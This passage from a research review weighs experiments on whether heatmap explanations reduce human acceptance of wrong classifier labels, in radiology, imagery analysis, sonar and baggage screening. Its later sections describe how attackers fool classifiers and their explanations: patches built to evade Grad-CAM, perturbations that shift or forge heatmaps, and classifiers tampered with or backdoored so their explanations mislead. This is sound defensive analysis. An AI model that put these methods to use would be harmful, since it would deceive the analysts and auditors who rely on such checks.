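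The effect of heatmaps similarly depended on whether the quality of the map matched the quality of the advice. When they did not match, as with a good map for wrong advice or a poor map for correct advice, accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than without an explanation. When they matched, a heatmap combined with a written explanation raised accuracy by more than four percentage points. That gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not.

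Poor heatmaps helped some participants catch errors. In one case, the classifier wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the badly rated explanations helped participants reject the suggestion. Participants who correctly disagreed with the AI also rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful. But a developer can't make heatmaps poor only when the advice is wrong.

Doctors may not notice how an explanation affects them. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Each physician received six correct pieces of advice and two incorrect ones. Half of the explanations were boxes around the supposed abnormality, and the other half were typical X-rays of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds.

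When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time if it was explained with boxes and 85.3% if it was explained with typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, and the difference between the formats was not significant. Boxes led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The format had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis. Because no group saw the advice without an explanation, the experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed to the errors physicians made after wrong advice.

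Evidence on dermatologists also suggests that attitudes are a poor guide to reliance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), on images where dermatologists and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust in the AI rose only very slightly with the overlap between its reasons and their own (correlation 0.087). If agreement about the reasons makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, questionnaires may miss most of the effect.

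### An experiment in which heatmaps halved automation bias

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), found a large benefit from heatmaps in the situation that matters most, when a trained reader gets wrong advice. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

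The recommendations used categories like those of BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. Radiologists saw the recommendation before answering in half of the altered readings, and after giving an answer in the other half. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the results.

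| Altered recommendations | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first, and the radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown second, and the radiologist gave up a correct answer for it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps helped the least experienced pair the most. When the recommendation came first, this pair followed 41.7% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced pair followed 30.0% without heatmaps and still followed about one in six with them.

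This evidence deserves weight because the experiment compares the same advice with and without a heatmap, directly measures acceptance of wrong advice, and tested specialists on a version of their daily work. The radiologists also do not seem to have become suspicious of all the AI's advice, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 86.2% alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope does not report their accuracy on those cases with the AI but no heatmap, which would show whether the heatmaps also led them to reject correct advice.

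The order of the sessions is a serious weakness. The heatmaps always came last, when each radiologist had already seen every mammogram twice and had read 200 cases with the AI. A radiologist who had come to distrust the program could easily remember that a month later, even after forgetting many of the images. The ophthalmologists in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues became faster with practice, which shows that doctors' use of such tools can change within one experiment. If half of the radiologists had seen the heatmaps in the second session, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of experience.

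Showing heatmaps late does not guarantee an improvement. The neurosurgeons also saw them last, and their overall accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. That figure does not measure how they responded to wrong advice, so it only partly answers the objection.

Another weakness is that the 360 altered readings in each session came from only six people at one hospital, with two in each experience group. The statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. It estimates that heatmaps multiplied the odds of automation bias by 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). Starting from 36.1%, that would lower the rate to roughly 24%, a reduction of a third instead of the half seen in the raw counts.

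Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the error rate was far higher than in a working clinic. The researchers therefore present the experiment as evidence that heatmaps can reduce the bias, not as an estimate of how common the bias is.

### Errors inside the model and errors added after it

In this experiment, unlike the others, the researchers created the wrong recommendations by changing the model's output. This may explain much of the benefit.

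Suppose a mammogram contains a cluster of tiny white specks. The model correctly rates it as suspicious, and the Grad-CAM heatmap is red over the specks. The researchers then change the recommendation to "probably benign" but leave the heatmap unchanged. The radiologist sees a reassuring label and a bright mark over something that looks like cancer. This conflict is a reason to look again.

If the model itself mistakes the specks for harmless ones, the label is again "probably benign", but the heatmap now shows what led the model to that label. It may highlight the specks as harmless, or highlight healthy tissue and leave the specks blue. Either way, the heatmap and the label come from the same mistaken calculation, so the heatmap is much less likely to contradict the label.

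A heatmap can therefore expose an error introduced after the model has produced its output, because the heatmap still contains information from the correct output. If the heatmaps helped in this way, the original scores for each category should work at least as well, since they would show the radiologist directly that the label had changed. An experiment could test this by giving one group the scores without a heatmap.

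The account depends on which output the heatmaps explained. AuntMinnieEurope describes the alteration as a change to the recommendation and the heatmaps as Grad-CAM output, which suggests that they came from the unaltered model, but it does not say so. If the researchers instead produced a map for the altered category, the heatmap would have supported the wrong label, and something else would have to explain the benefit, such as more careful reading or the order of the sessions.

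Even a map from the unaltered model would not reveal every change, because the maps for "suspicious" and "highly suspicious" might look the same after rescaling. The contradiction should be clearest when the change is from something worrying to nothing worrying, or the reverse.

In the vehicle park, the heatmap might not reveal even an added error. If a faulty table in the software printed "tank" whenever the classifier answered "truck", the heatmap would explain the correct answer, "truck", but it would highlight the same vehicle as a map for "tank". Mammography is a more favourable case because a mark on the image is itself a sign that something may be wrong there.

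Heatmaps can also expose some errors made inside a model, such as a tumour reported where a radiologist can see only normal tissue. This is supported by interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and notice local errors, but not evaluate how the system reached its overall classification.

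### Where the error arose and whether the explanation fitted it

The experiments look less contradictory when grouped by what caused the error and by whether the explanation plausibly supported the wrong label.

| Experiment | Origin of the wrong output | Did the explanation fit the wrong label? | Result with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Model's own mistakes | Not rated | Not reported separately; more overdiagnosis of healthy eyes |
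| Kayser and colleagues, accurate explanations | Model's own mistakes | Often | Accuracy fell as explanations became more accurate |
| Kayser and colleagues, inaccurate explanations | Model's own mistakes | Less often | Heatmaps helped some participants reject the advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Bias built into the model | No, it highlighted irrelevant features | No significant benefit |
| 220 physicians with boxes or typical X-rays | Researchers' simulated advice | Yes, by design | No significant difference between formats |
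| Pesapane and colleagues | Change made after the model | Probably not | Automation bias fell from 36.1% to 17.8% |

The entries for Kayser and colleagues required some interpretation, because their radiologists rated whether an explanation was factually accurate, not whether it supported the label. Still, the two rows suggest that explanations do the most harm when they convincingly support a wrong answer.

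The biased models show that a poor fit is not enough to protect the reader. Skill may explain part of the difference. Breast radiologists read mammograms for a living, while hospital clinicians read X-rays as one part of their work and may not have realised that the model was responding to bone density. The maps also gave different information. A biased model's map shows at most that the prediction had a poor basis, so the clinician must still find the right diagnosis alone, whereas a map from an unaltered mammography model points to the finding the radiologist needs to see.

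When a classifier mistakes a truck for a tank, the error usually arises inside the model, and the heatmap usually covers the vehicle. This is much closer to the accurate explanations of wrong advice in *Fool Me Once?* than to the altered mammogram recommendations, so an intelligence agency should not expect heatmaps to halve the number of false labels its analysts accept.

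## Experiments with imagery analysts, sonar operators and baggage screening

Few published experiments resemble intelligence work. In one, working imagery analysts saw a table of statistics instead of a heatmap. Sonar operators have used heatmaps on images of the seabed, and laypeople have used them on X-rays of baggage.

### Counting cars in satellite images

For *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) recruited 75 analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence, the study of places and activities through imagery and maps. Hood came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which does this work for the US government, and ran the research as a fellow of the National Intelligence University. The 47 analysts who finished had worked with imagery for an average of eight years.

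Each analyst counted the four-door sedans in four satellite images. The images were blurry, and some of the cars could have been two-door sedans or hatchbacks. Two geospatial analysts had counted the sedans beforehand, agreeing on 92% and settling the rest by discussion. Their counts served as the right answers.

Each image came with a count that the analysts believed was from an AI system. About half the analysts saw only that number. The others saw a table of six statistical models that listed each model's count, its coefficients for features such as length, size and shadow, and two scores for how well it fitted its data. Hood told these analysts that the model with the lowest scores gave the preferred count. In the practice example, that model counted 4 sedans and the other five counted between 6 and 26.

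Hood calls the table the more explainable format, but it doesn't show which cars the program counted, so an analyst cannot check any of them.

Analysts who saw the table were nevertheless more accurate. Their counts were off by 3.94 cars on average, compared with 6.06 for those who saw the single number (p = 0.03).

#### How random advice separates reliance from accuracy

An analyst who copies an accurate machine gives the same answers as one who counts carefully, so a good score doesn't show how the analyst reached it. Hood therefore used invented machine counts, drawn at random by software from a range centred on the right answer, which made them right on average but individually unreliable. For each answer, Hood measured error as the distance from the right count and reliance as the distance from the machine's count, with a smaller distance meaning more reliance.

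Suppose an image contains 20 sedans and the machine reports 26. An analyst who answers 21 is off by 1 and differs from the machine's count by 5, while an analyst who copies the machine is off by 6 and differs from its count by 0.

On average, analysts' answers were 5.0 cars from the machine's count with the table and 6.0 with the single number, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.26). Hood concludes that the table made analysts more accurate without making them rely more on the machine.

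The two measures are not fully independent, though. The machine's counts scatter around the right answer, so among analysts who ignore the machine, those who count well will tend to be closer to its counts than those who count badly. If the right answer is 20 and the machine reports either 16 or 24, someone who always answers 20 is 4 away each time, while someone who always answers 30 is 10 away on average. The smaller distance in the table group may therefore reflect only better counting. This supports the conclusion that the table did not increase reliance, but it also makes distance a poor measure of how much anyone relied on the machine. The experiment had no group without machine counts to serve as a baseline.

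The table may have helped by showing how unreliable the program was. An analyst who sees six models count anything from 4 to 26 sedans in the same car park has good reason to count the cars again. If so, a bare list of the six counts would have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

#### Dropouts and inconsistent figures

More than a third of the analysts left before the end (16 of the 38 who saw the table and 12 of the 37 who saw the single number). The difference in dropout was not significant, but if the table led less patient analysts to leave, those who remained would have been more careful counters to begin with, and their care would look like an effect of the table.

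The reported effect size is also much too large. Hood gives a Cohen's d (the difference between two group means in standard deviations) of 3.35, but this comes from dividing by standard errors, which are much smaller than standard deviations and are mislabeled as them in the text. The test statistic implies a d of roughly 0.7, which is still substantial, though the estimate is imprecise with only 47 people.

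The monograph's text and tables are inconsistent about how the analysts felt. According to its opening summary, participants reported relying more on the machine when they received the more explainable format. The table for this experiment shows the reverse, with average ratings of 3.35 for analysts who saw the table of models and 3.72 for those who saw the single number. The monograph also gives conflicting accounts of whether the table of models made analysts dislike the AI less or more. These contradictions do not affect the error counts, but they make the findings about attitudes unreliable.

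Most of the machine's counts were wrong, so the experiment exposed analysts to bad advice. But the analysts gave a number instead of accepting or rejecting an output, and the results contain no rate at which they accepted wrong outputs.

### A choice of explanation format

Hood's next experiment, which used text instead of images, tested whether people do better when they can choose how much explanation they receive. In it, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted the spelling and grammar mistakes in short passages. Half could choose between the single number and the table of models, and Hood assigned a format to the rest.

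| | Recruited | Finished | Average error, single number | Average error, table of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format assigned | 62 | 28 (45%) | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| Format chosen | 62 | 55 (89%) | 3.35 | 3.46 |

People again did better with the table when Hood assigned the format. When they chose the format themselves, it made almost no difference, and both groups did nearly as well as those assigned the table. Of the 55 people who chose and finished, 38 took the simpler format, the single number. Neither the format nor the choice had a detectable effect on how closely people followed the machine.

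The clearest result is that people with a choice were about twice as likely to finish. This difference also weakens the comparison of errors, because each average in the first row comes from only 14 people, fewer than half of the original group. Hood suggests that people with a choice worked harder, but also reports that they spent no more time on the task.

The text also gives the wrong average errors. Its figures, 3.30 with the table and 3.90 with the single number, are the averages for self-reported reliance. These reliance averages also contradict the four group averages from which they derive. They show more reliance among people with the single number, while the group averages show more among people with the table, so one set of labels must be reversed.

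Hood also ran two experiments with laypeople standing in for analysts who decide whether to accept a machine's recommendation. Participants judged whether invented film posters would appeal to other people. Hood gave some of them tips that led them to see themselves as experts and gave others useless tips. The self-described novices accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, such as from "likely" to "a 75-percent probability". In the larger experiment, with 157 people, these novices accepted an average of 4.5 recommendations after a change and 3.9 without one. The only right answer was the majority's opinion, and Hood did not analyse accuracy, so the results are evidence about willingness to accept advice rather than overreliance. They suggest that a trivial change to a display can alter how often inexperienced people agree with a machine.

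### Heatmaps for mine hunters

Navies search for mines with synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many positions along a vehicle's path into a detailed picture of the seabed. An operator then decides whether each object is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. Classifiers can do this nearly as well as human experts, but operators have been slow to accept them.

Richard and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help sonar operators, and describe the results in *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment* (2022) and *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024). They computed heatmaps for convolutional networks that classify sonar images, and gave operators different amounts of help, from none to a classifier's output with an explanation. They measured how often operators classified objects correctly and raised false alarms, and how long they took.

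Heatmaps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, though half of the operators still saw some use in them. The two papers summarise these findings in almost the same words, so they probably describe the same tests and should count as one piece of evidence.

This evidence is still valuable because it concerns military operators, heatmaps and images that are hard to interpret. The extra time matters more at sea than in a laboratory, since an operator may have a long survey to complete. The findings also fit Vasconcelos and colleagues' account that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking easier.

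One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that trained operators already examine the features a heatmap would highlight. An object on the seabed usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, and operators check both.

Operators' classifications did not improve, but this does not show how the heatmaps affected their decisions when the classifier was wrong. Operators may have accepted more correct outputs and more wrong ones, as with the invented heatmap A, or the heatmaps may have had no effect on their decisions. The overall rates of correct classifications and false alarms cannot distinguish these possibilities, because an operator can raise a false alarm without prompting from the classifier. A null result also does not rule out a modest benefit, particularly in tests with specialists, who are hard to recruit in large numbers.

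### Baggage screening with heatmaps and similar examples

Like an imagery analyst, a baggage screener searches a cluttered image under time pressure and decides whether to trust a detector. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, simulated this work with 280 American adults recruited online. After a short tutorial, the participants examined X-rays of 39 bags for guns, knives and tools such as wrenches.

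For each bag, participants saw the detector's result and said whether they agreed with it. They could then open the bag to see what was in it, but had to wait ten seconds to do so. They earned 15 cents for each bag they got right and had 30 minutes for the task. The detector was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. Wang and colleagues created the errors by changing the detector's results on bags that were easy to read, because they wanted participants to notice them.

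The "severity" in the paper's title refers to the type of error. Half of the participants saw three false alarms, in which the detector reported a prohibited object that was not there. The other half saw three misses, which would be more dangerous at an airport.

Some participants saw heatmaps made with class activation mapping, the method Grad-CAM builds on. The heatmaps darkened the X-ray except for the areas that had contributed most to the detection. Other participants saw two similar objects from the training images, always of the class the detector had reported. A control group saw no explanation.

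#### Fewer wrong results accepted than with similar examples

When the detector made its three errors, participants in the heatmap groups agreed with it less often than those in the similar-example groups. Their odds of agreeing were 0.30 times as high (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). For example, if the similar-example groups had accepted 30% of the wrong results, the heatmap groups would have accepted about 11%. The heatmap groups also made more accurate final decisions on those bags. When the detector was right, the groups agreed with it about equally often and were about equally accurate.

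This looks like what designers hope for, since people accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer correct ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps showed people where the detector had focused on the wrong areas, while the similar objects gave them false confidence.

That interpretation is doubtful, because most people in the heatmap groups saw no heatmap on the bags where the detector was wrong. Wang and colleagues also varied when the explanations appeared. One group always received them, another only on request, and another only for difficult bags. All three of the detector's errors occurred on easy bags. When the detector found nothing, participants received a sentence saying so instead of a heatmap.

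| When explanations appeared | Explanation on a false alarm | Explanation on a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Heatmap | Sentence |
| On request | Heatmap, if requested | Sentence, if requested |
| Difficult bags only | None | None |

Only one of these six conditions, with about 20 people, guaranteed that participants saw a heatmap with a wrong result. The published comparison averages over all six, so part of the difference between heatmaps and similar examples may come from habits people formed on the first 12 bags rather than from what a heatmap showed about the error.

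#### No detectable difference from no explanation

The comparison with the control group, which covers the 121 people who either always received an explanation or never did, is more useful for deciding whether to add a heatmap. People shown heatmaps agreed with the detector about as often as those given no explanation (p = 0.496), while people shown similar examples agreed more often than either group. Wang and colleagues found no significant evidence that these differences depended on whether the detector was right (p = 0.203).

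The simplest reading is that similar examples made people more accepting of the classifier's labels, rather than that heatmaps made them more careful. This agrees with the bird experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which photographs that matched the classifier's label made it more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Here, too, the examples matched the label, because they all came from the reported class.

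The experiment also made errors unusually easy to catch. In a pilot study, people without AI help were right on 91.3% of bags, so they could usually see when the detector was wrong. An analyst who cannot tell a truck from a tank in a blurred image cannot check a classifier's answer this way. Wang and colleagues also added the errors deliberately, as Pesapane and colleagues did with their mammograms, so the explanations may not resemble those that accompany a detector's own mistakes.

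Wang and colleagues removed a participant who agreed with all three wrong results, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. Removing one person among 281 barely changes the averages, but extreme overreliance would also lead someone to accept every wrong result.

#### Misses and false alarms

Participants' odds of opening a bag were 3.4 times as high when the detector had falsely reported an object as when it had missed one. Those who could request explanations also did so far more often for false alarms than for misses, perhaps because they had learned that the explanation for an empty result was only a sentence.

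This points to a limit of heatmaps in imagery analysis. In the vehicle park, a heatmap can accompany a box around a vehicle, but if the program misses a tank under camouflage netting, it produces neither a box nor a heatmap, and the analyst gets no prompt to look again.

Participants who had seen the detector's false alarms rated it as more harmful and as having less integrity than those who had seen its misses, although misses are the more dangerous error. Participants who received explanations on request expressed more trust in the detector than those who always received them, but the timing of explanations had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with it (p = 0.928).

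### The missing test with working analysts

A non-exhaustive search for defence and geospatial studies from 2025 and 2026 found only the baggage experiment. Neither that search nor the older work yielded a published test of how often working imagery analysts accept wrong labels shown with heatmaps. Agencies may have run such tests without publishing them.

Wang and colleagues have begun a field study with officers of the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports. The study could show whether their results hold for people who do the job, although the officers have experience with baggage, not with vehicles seen from above. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes a joint project of the US Air Force and MIT on explanations and their role in operational work. It names weather radar maps for flight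 planning, medical images and cyber vulnerability assessments as case studies.

The missing experiment could be run with a practical number of analysts. Suppose that 47 people, as many as finished Hood's car-counting task, each judged 100 vehicle labels, of which 20 were wrong. Half of the labels would come with a heatmap, and each image would have a heatmap for some analysts but not others. That would give 470 decisions on wrong labels in each condition. If analysts accepted 40% of wrong labels without heatmaps and 30% with them, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about six points either way, by a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent. Measuring a difference of two or three points would require many more decisions.

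The images would be harder to obtain than the analysts. The wrong labels would have to be a classifier's own mistakes, since a heatmap may expose an altered label more easily than a genuine error. The experimenters would also need to know what each vehicle really was. The car-counting experiment used agreement between two analysts as its standard, but that would not be enough to identify a blurred vehicle.

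## What deceptive images do to a heatmap and its reader

In the experiments so far, wrong labels came from a classifier's own mistakes or from researchers who added them. In intelligence work, an opponent may also cause them by changing the scene that a satellite photographs, changing the image file afterwards, or tampering with the classifier before anyone uses it. An adversarial image is an image altered or chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. A decoy is a physical object built to pass for a real target.

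| Deception | What the heatmap would show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Colour on the decoy, as on a real vehicle | Reasoning |
| Concealed vehicle | No map, because the program reports no object | Experiments on evading detectors, reasoning about the map |
| Printed adversarial pattern | Colour on the pattern, unless its designer has prevented this | Experiments with patterns added digitally to everyday photographs |
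| Small pixel changes | A plausible map for a wrong label, or a strange map for a correct one | Experiments, mostly on everyday photographs |
| Simulated fog on an overhead image | Colour on the background instead of the object | Published examples from one experiment |
| Generated or edited satellite image | Colour on the false object, as on a real one | Reasoning |
| Tampered classifier | Whatever the tamperer trained it to show | Experiments on everyday photographs and images of eyes |

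### Decoys, concealment and printed patterns

Suppose an army puts an inflatable tank in the vehicle park. The classifier labels it "tank" because it has the outline of a hull, a turret and a barrel, and the heatmap highlights those parts. The heatmap is accurate, because the classifier did rely on them. The error is in the step from "looks like a tank" to "is a tank", which no heatmap shows. If the classifier also relied on tracks in the mud, a decoy without tracks might get a lower score, but rescaling the heatmap would hide that from anyone who looked only at the colours.

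A vehicle that the program misses gets no box and no heatmap. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a way to cause such misses in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes. The attack weakens the target's echo, but limits where and by how much so that an electronic jammer could in principle do the same. Software could draw a "tank" map for every area where the program found nothing, but after rescaling, almost all of them would have a red patch somewhere.

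An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that pushes a classifier towards a wrong label. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) tested whether Grad-CAM reveals such patches in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. They pasted a square patch into the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, usually away from the main object. The patch covered 8.2% of the image, so a uniform heatmap would have put 8.2% of its colour there.

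| | Ordinary patch | Patch designed to avoid the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs given the attacker's chosen label | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| Share of the map's colour on the patch | 76.26% | 6.80% |

Grad-CAM clearly exposes an ordinary patch. To hide a patch from Grad-CAM, the team searched for a pattern that produced the chosen label and kept the heatmap's colour away from the patch. Hiding the patch reduced the attacker's successes by about a fifth. An attacker who will accept any wrong label loses almost no successes, because a hidden patch of that kind left only 0.05% of photographs with their original label and attracted 2.6% of the colour.

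Only the patch had changed, so the cause of the new label had to be inside it, yet Grad-CAM highlighted other parts of the image. A method that covers small parts of the image in turn also failed to reveal the patches, although Subramanya and colleagues had designed them to evade only Grad-CAM.

They added the patches digitally rather than photographing them from above. At half a metre per pixel, their 64-pixel patch would be 32 metres wide on the ground. A pattern painted on a vehicle would have to work at a much smaller size. But unlike a patch in the corner, it would be part of the vehicle, so any heatmap colour on it would also be on the vehicle, and even an ordinary patch might produce a plausible map.

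### A new map for the same label

Someone who can edit the image file has much finer control. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made invisibly small changes to 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The network's labels stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed, but the heatmaps shifted. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the heatmap's colour from the truck to a cloud above it.

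Deliberate changes to the images altered the maps the most, but random noise of the same strength also altered them. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed among the top 1,000. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the tested methods to manipulate.

Explanations by example were fragile too. Ghorbani and colleagues altered photographs of roses and sunflowers and recalculated which training images had most influenced each label. On average, only two of the five most influential images remained in the top five.

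Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can also choose what the new map looks like. They gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. They attacked 100 photographs for each of six heatmap methods, including integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM. The classifier's label stayed the same in every case.

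These attacks work because a gradient map records the slope of the score at one point, and two almost identical images can have the same score but different slopes. Suppose an image has two pixels and the score is the brightness of the brighter one. If the brightnesses are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.51 and the gradient is 1 for the left pixel and 0 for the right. If they are 0.50 and 0.51, the score is still 0.51, but the gradients are now 0 and 1, so the heatmap highlights the right pixel instead of the left.

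Networks contain a great many such switches, because their units typically pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing this sharp corner with a smooth curve when computing the heatmap:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

Lowering β rounds off the corner, which is almost sharp when β is large. The two-pixel score equals the right pixel's brightness plus any amount by which the left pixel is brighter. With the smooth curve and a β of 1, the swap moves the gradients from about 0.502 and 0.498 to about 0.498 and 0.502, so the map barely changes.

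The team also proved that a smoothed network's gradient map, scaled to a fixed length, changes by at most β × C × d between two images. C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance between the images, measured along a path on which the score stays constant. In their tests, smoothing recovered the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less effective, but manipulation was still possible.

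Early attacks of this kind required access to the network's internals. The attack in *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations. It blends traces of an image from the classifier's second-ranked class into the original. The attack changed the maps of a ResNet and a vision transformer far more than random noise did, and it worked better on the transformer. Pesce and colleagues tested versions ranging from invisible to quite visible, so a careful reader might notice the strongest ones.

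An opponent could use such an attack to make analysts reject a correct label. Distrusting strange maps protects analysts against accidental errors, but if the classifier correctly labels an image "tank" and the map highlights the tree line, an analyst with that habit may dismiss a real tank.

Training a classifier on attacked images, a common defence, has mixed effects on heatmaps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that it typically makes maps sparser and steadier when the input changes. But by a measure that accounts for the classifier's output, the maps can become less steady, changing noticeably even though the prediction stays the same. The paper adds a smoothing step inside the network to counter this.

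### A new label with a plausible map

The opposite attack, which changes the label to a wrong one but leaves the heatmap looking reasonable, matters more for overreliance. This can happen even when the attacker makes no special effort to preserve the heatmap. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compared Grad-CAM maps from before and after several attacks on the label, and for one attack the two maps were very similar.

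An attacker can also change the label and control the explanation at the same time. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) did this with signals recorded over time instead of images. On heart recordings, the attack changed the label 95% of the time, and the explanations scored 0.713 out of 1 for alignment. With a closely related explanation method, the attack changed the label 94% of the time but the alignment score was only 0.419, so control over the explanation depended on the method.

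*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that an attack must suit the task, the kind of explanation and the viewer's expertise. Changing "truck" to "tank" is an easy case because the attacker only has to change the label and leave the heatmap over the vehicle.

### Fog, infrared and radar

Attacks on overhead images sometimes leave a clue in the heatmap. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added simulated fog to overhead photographs and adjusted its pattern until the classifier gave a wrong label. In their examples, Grad-CAM highlights an aeroplane in the original photograph and the surrounding ground in the foggy one. The aeroplane is still easy to see, so an analyst would have good reason to doubt the label.

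The fog changed about 97% of labels in a collection with 21 types of land use when the attackers had access to the classifier. Against classifiers they had not used to design the fog, it succeeded 52% of the time on that collection and 84% on a larger one. Ordinary JPEG compression greatly reduced the success rate in some cases, from over 90% to 30% against ResNet-50. Zhuang and colleagues give examples of the shifted maps but don't report how often the shift occurs. They also added the fog by computer, and nobody can shape real fog that precisely.

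A shifted map can also support the wrong label. *AirflowAttack* (2026) altered infrared overhead images to deceive models that process both images and text. In one example, the prediction changed from "stadium" to "parking lots", and the model's attention moved from the sports field to a texture resembling a car park. An analyst would see some evidence for the false label in that map.

Saliency maps of radar images may look strange even without an attack. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) worked with radar images of ten types of vehicle. Their classifiers were right on 96% to nearly 100% of the test images, yet in the published examples Grad-CAM highlighted the background more than the vehicle.

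An odd map is a more useful warning when ordinary images rarely produce one. Suppose that one image in a hundred is an attack, and that the map highlights the background in 80% of attacked images. If the map also highlights the background in 5% of ordinary images, about 14% of the images with odd maps are attacks. If that figure is 60%, as might happen with radar, only about 1.3% of them are attacks, barely more than the 1% among all images.

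The attack by Zhang and colleagues warps the radar image slightly, and the background more than the vehicle. It changed 79% of correct labels on average across eight networks. Training on attacked images reduced its success rate against a ResNet from 82% to 63%. The same distortion would be hard to produce outside a computer, because an opponent would have to alter the radar signal itself.

### Generated and edited satellite images

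A vehicle classifier has learned to tell tanks from trucks but not to detect fake photographs. If someone pastes a tank into a photograph of an empty field, or generates the whole scene, the classifier finds the same features as in a real photograph. Its heatmap should cover the false tank, as it would cover a decoy.

A detector of fake images is designed for that other question, and its heatmap could be more useful. If it highlights one corner of the vehicle park, the analyst can compare that corner with another satellite's image from the same day. Every part of a wholly generated scene is false, so there is no single altered spot for the heatmap to highlight.

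The heatmap would also have to highlight the right part of the image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* tested one heatmap that did worse than a random one, and an analyst who trusted it would examine the wrong part. That comparison involved no human readers, so it cannot show whether people catch more fakes with a heatmap than without one.

### A classifier trained to mislead

The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists poisoned training data, altered models and backdoors among the most common attacks on explanations. These attacks matter to an agency that buys a classifier or trains one on outside data.

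Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to produce false maps without losing accuracy. The training rewarded both correct labels and maps that coloured the edges of the image. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the tampering. Analysts would soon become suspicious if every map coloured the edges, but a tamperer could reassure them by training the network to produce maps that always cover the vehicle.

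Grad-CAM is open to this because it explains one class score by itself, whereas the classifier's decision depends on the differences between scores. With two classes, the probability of "tank" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(y₁ − y₂))

where y₁ is the score for "tank" and y₂ the score for "truck". Scores of 5 and 3 give 88%. Suppose that a tamperer makes the network add ten times the brightness of the image's edge to both scores. The difference is still 2 and the probability still 88%, but the "tank" score now rises steeply with the brightness of the edge, so the map can light up there.

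Piland and colleagues therefore compute the map from the score for one class minus the average score of the other classes, so anything added equally to all the scores cancels out. They report that the new maps match Grad-CAM on untampered networks and resist this tampering much better. A tamperer who knew about the defence might train the network to falsify the new maps as well.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the classifier behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular marking on a vehicle's roof. Testing the classifier on ordinary images would therefore give an agency no warning. *Birds look like cars* (2025) uses extra training to build a backdoor into classifiers that explain their answers by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. The training changes the label only when the trigger is present, but it manipulates the explanations whether or not the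 trigger is there.

### People judging attacked photographs

In their experiment with photographs of dogs and everyday objects, Nguyen and colleagues altered 150 of each kind and did not tell participants which ones. They had to use a fairly strong attack, because when they saved more weakly altered photographs as JPEG files, the classifier mostly labeled them correctly again.

The paper presents most of its results for attacked photographs in a chart. A third of the photographs were attacked, so the approximate rates below can be calculated from the averages for all photographs and the averages for unaltered photographs in the appendix. The calculation reproduces the one exact figure in the paper's text, an accuracy of 75.07% for people who saw similar photographs of objects.

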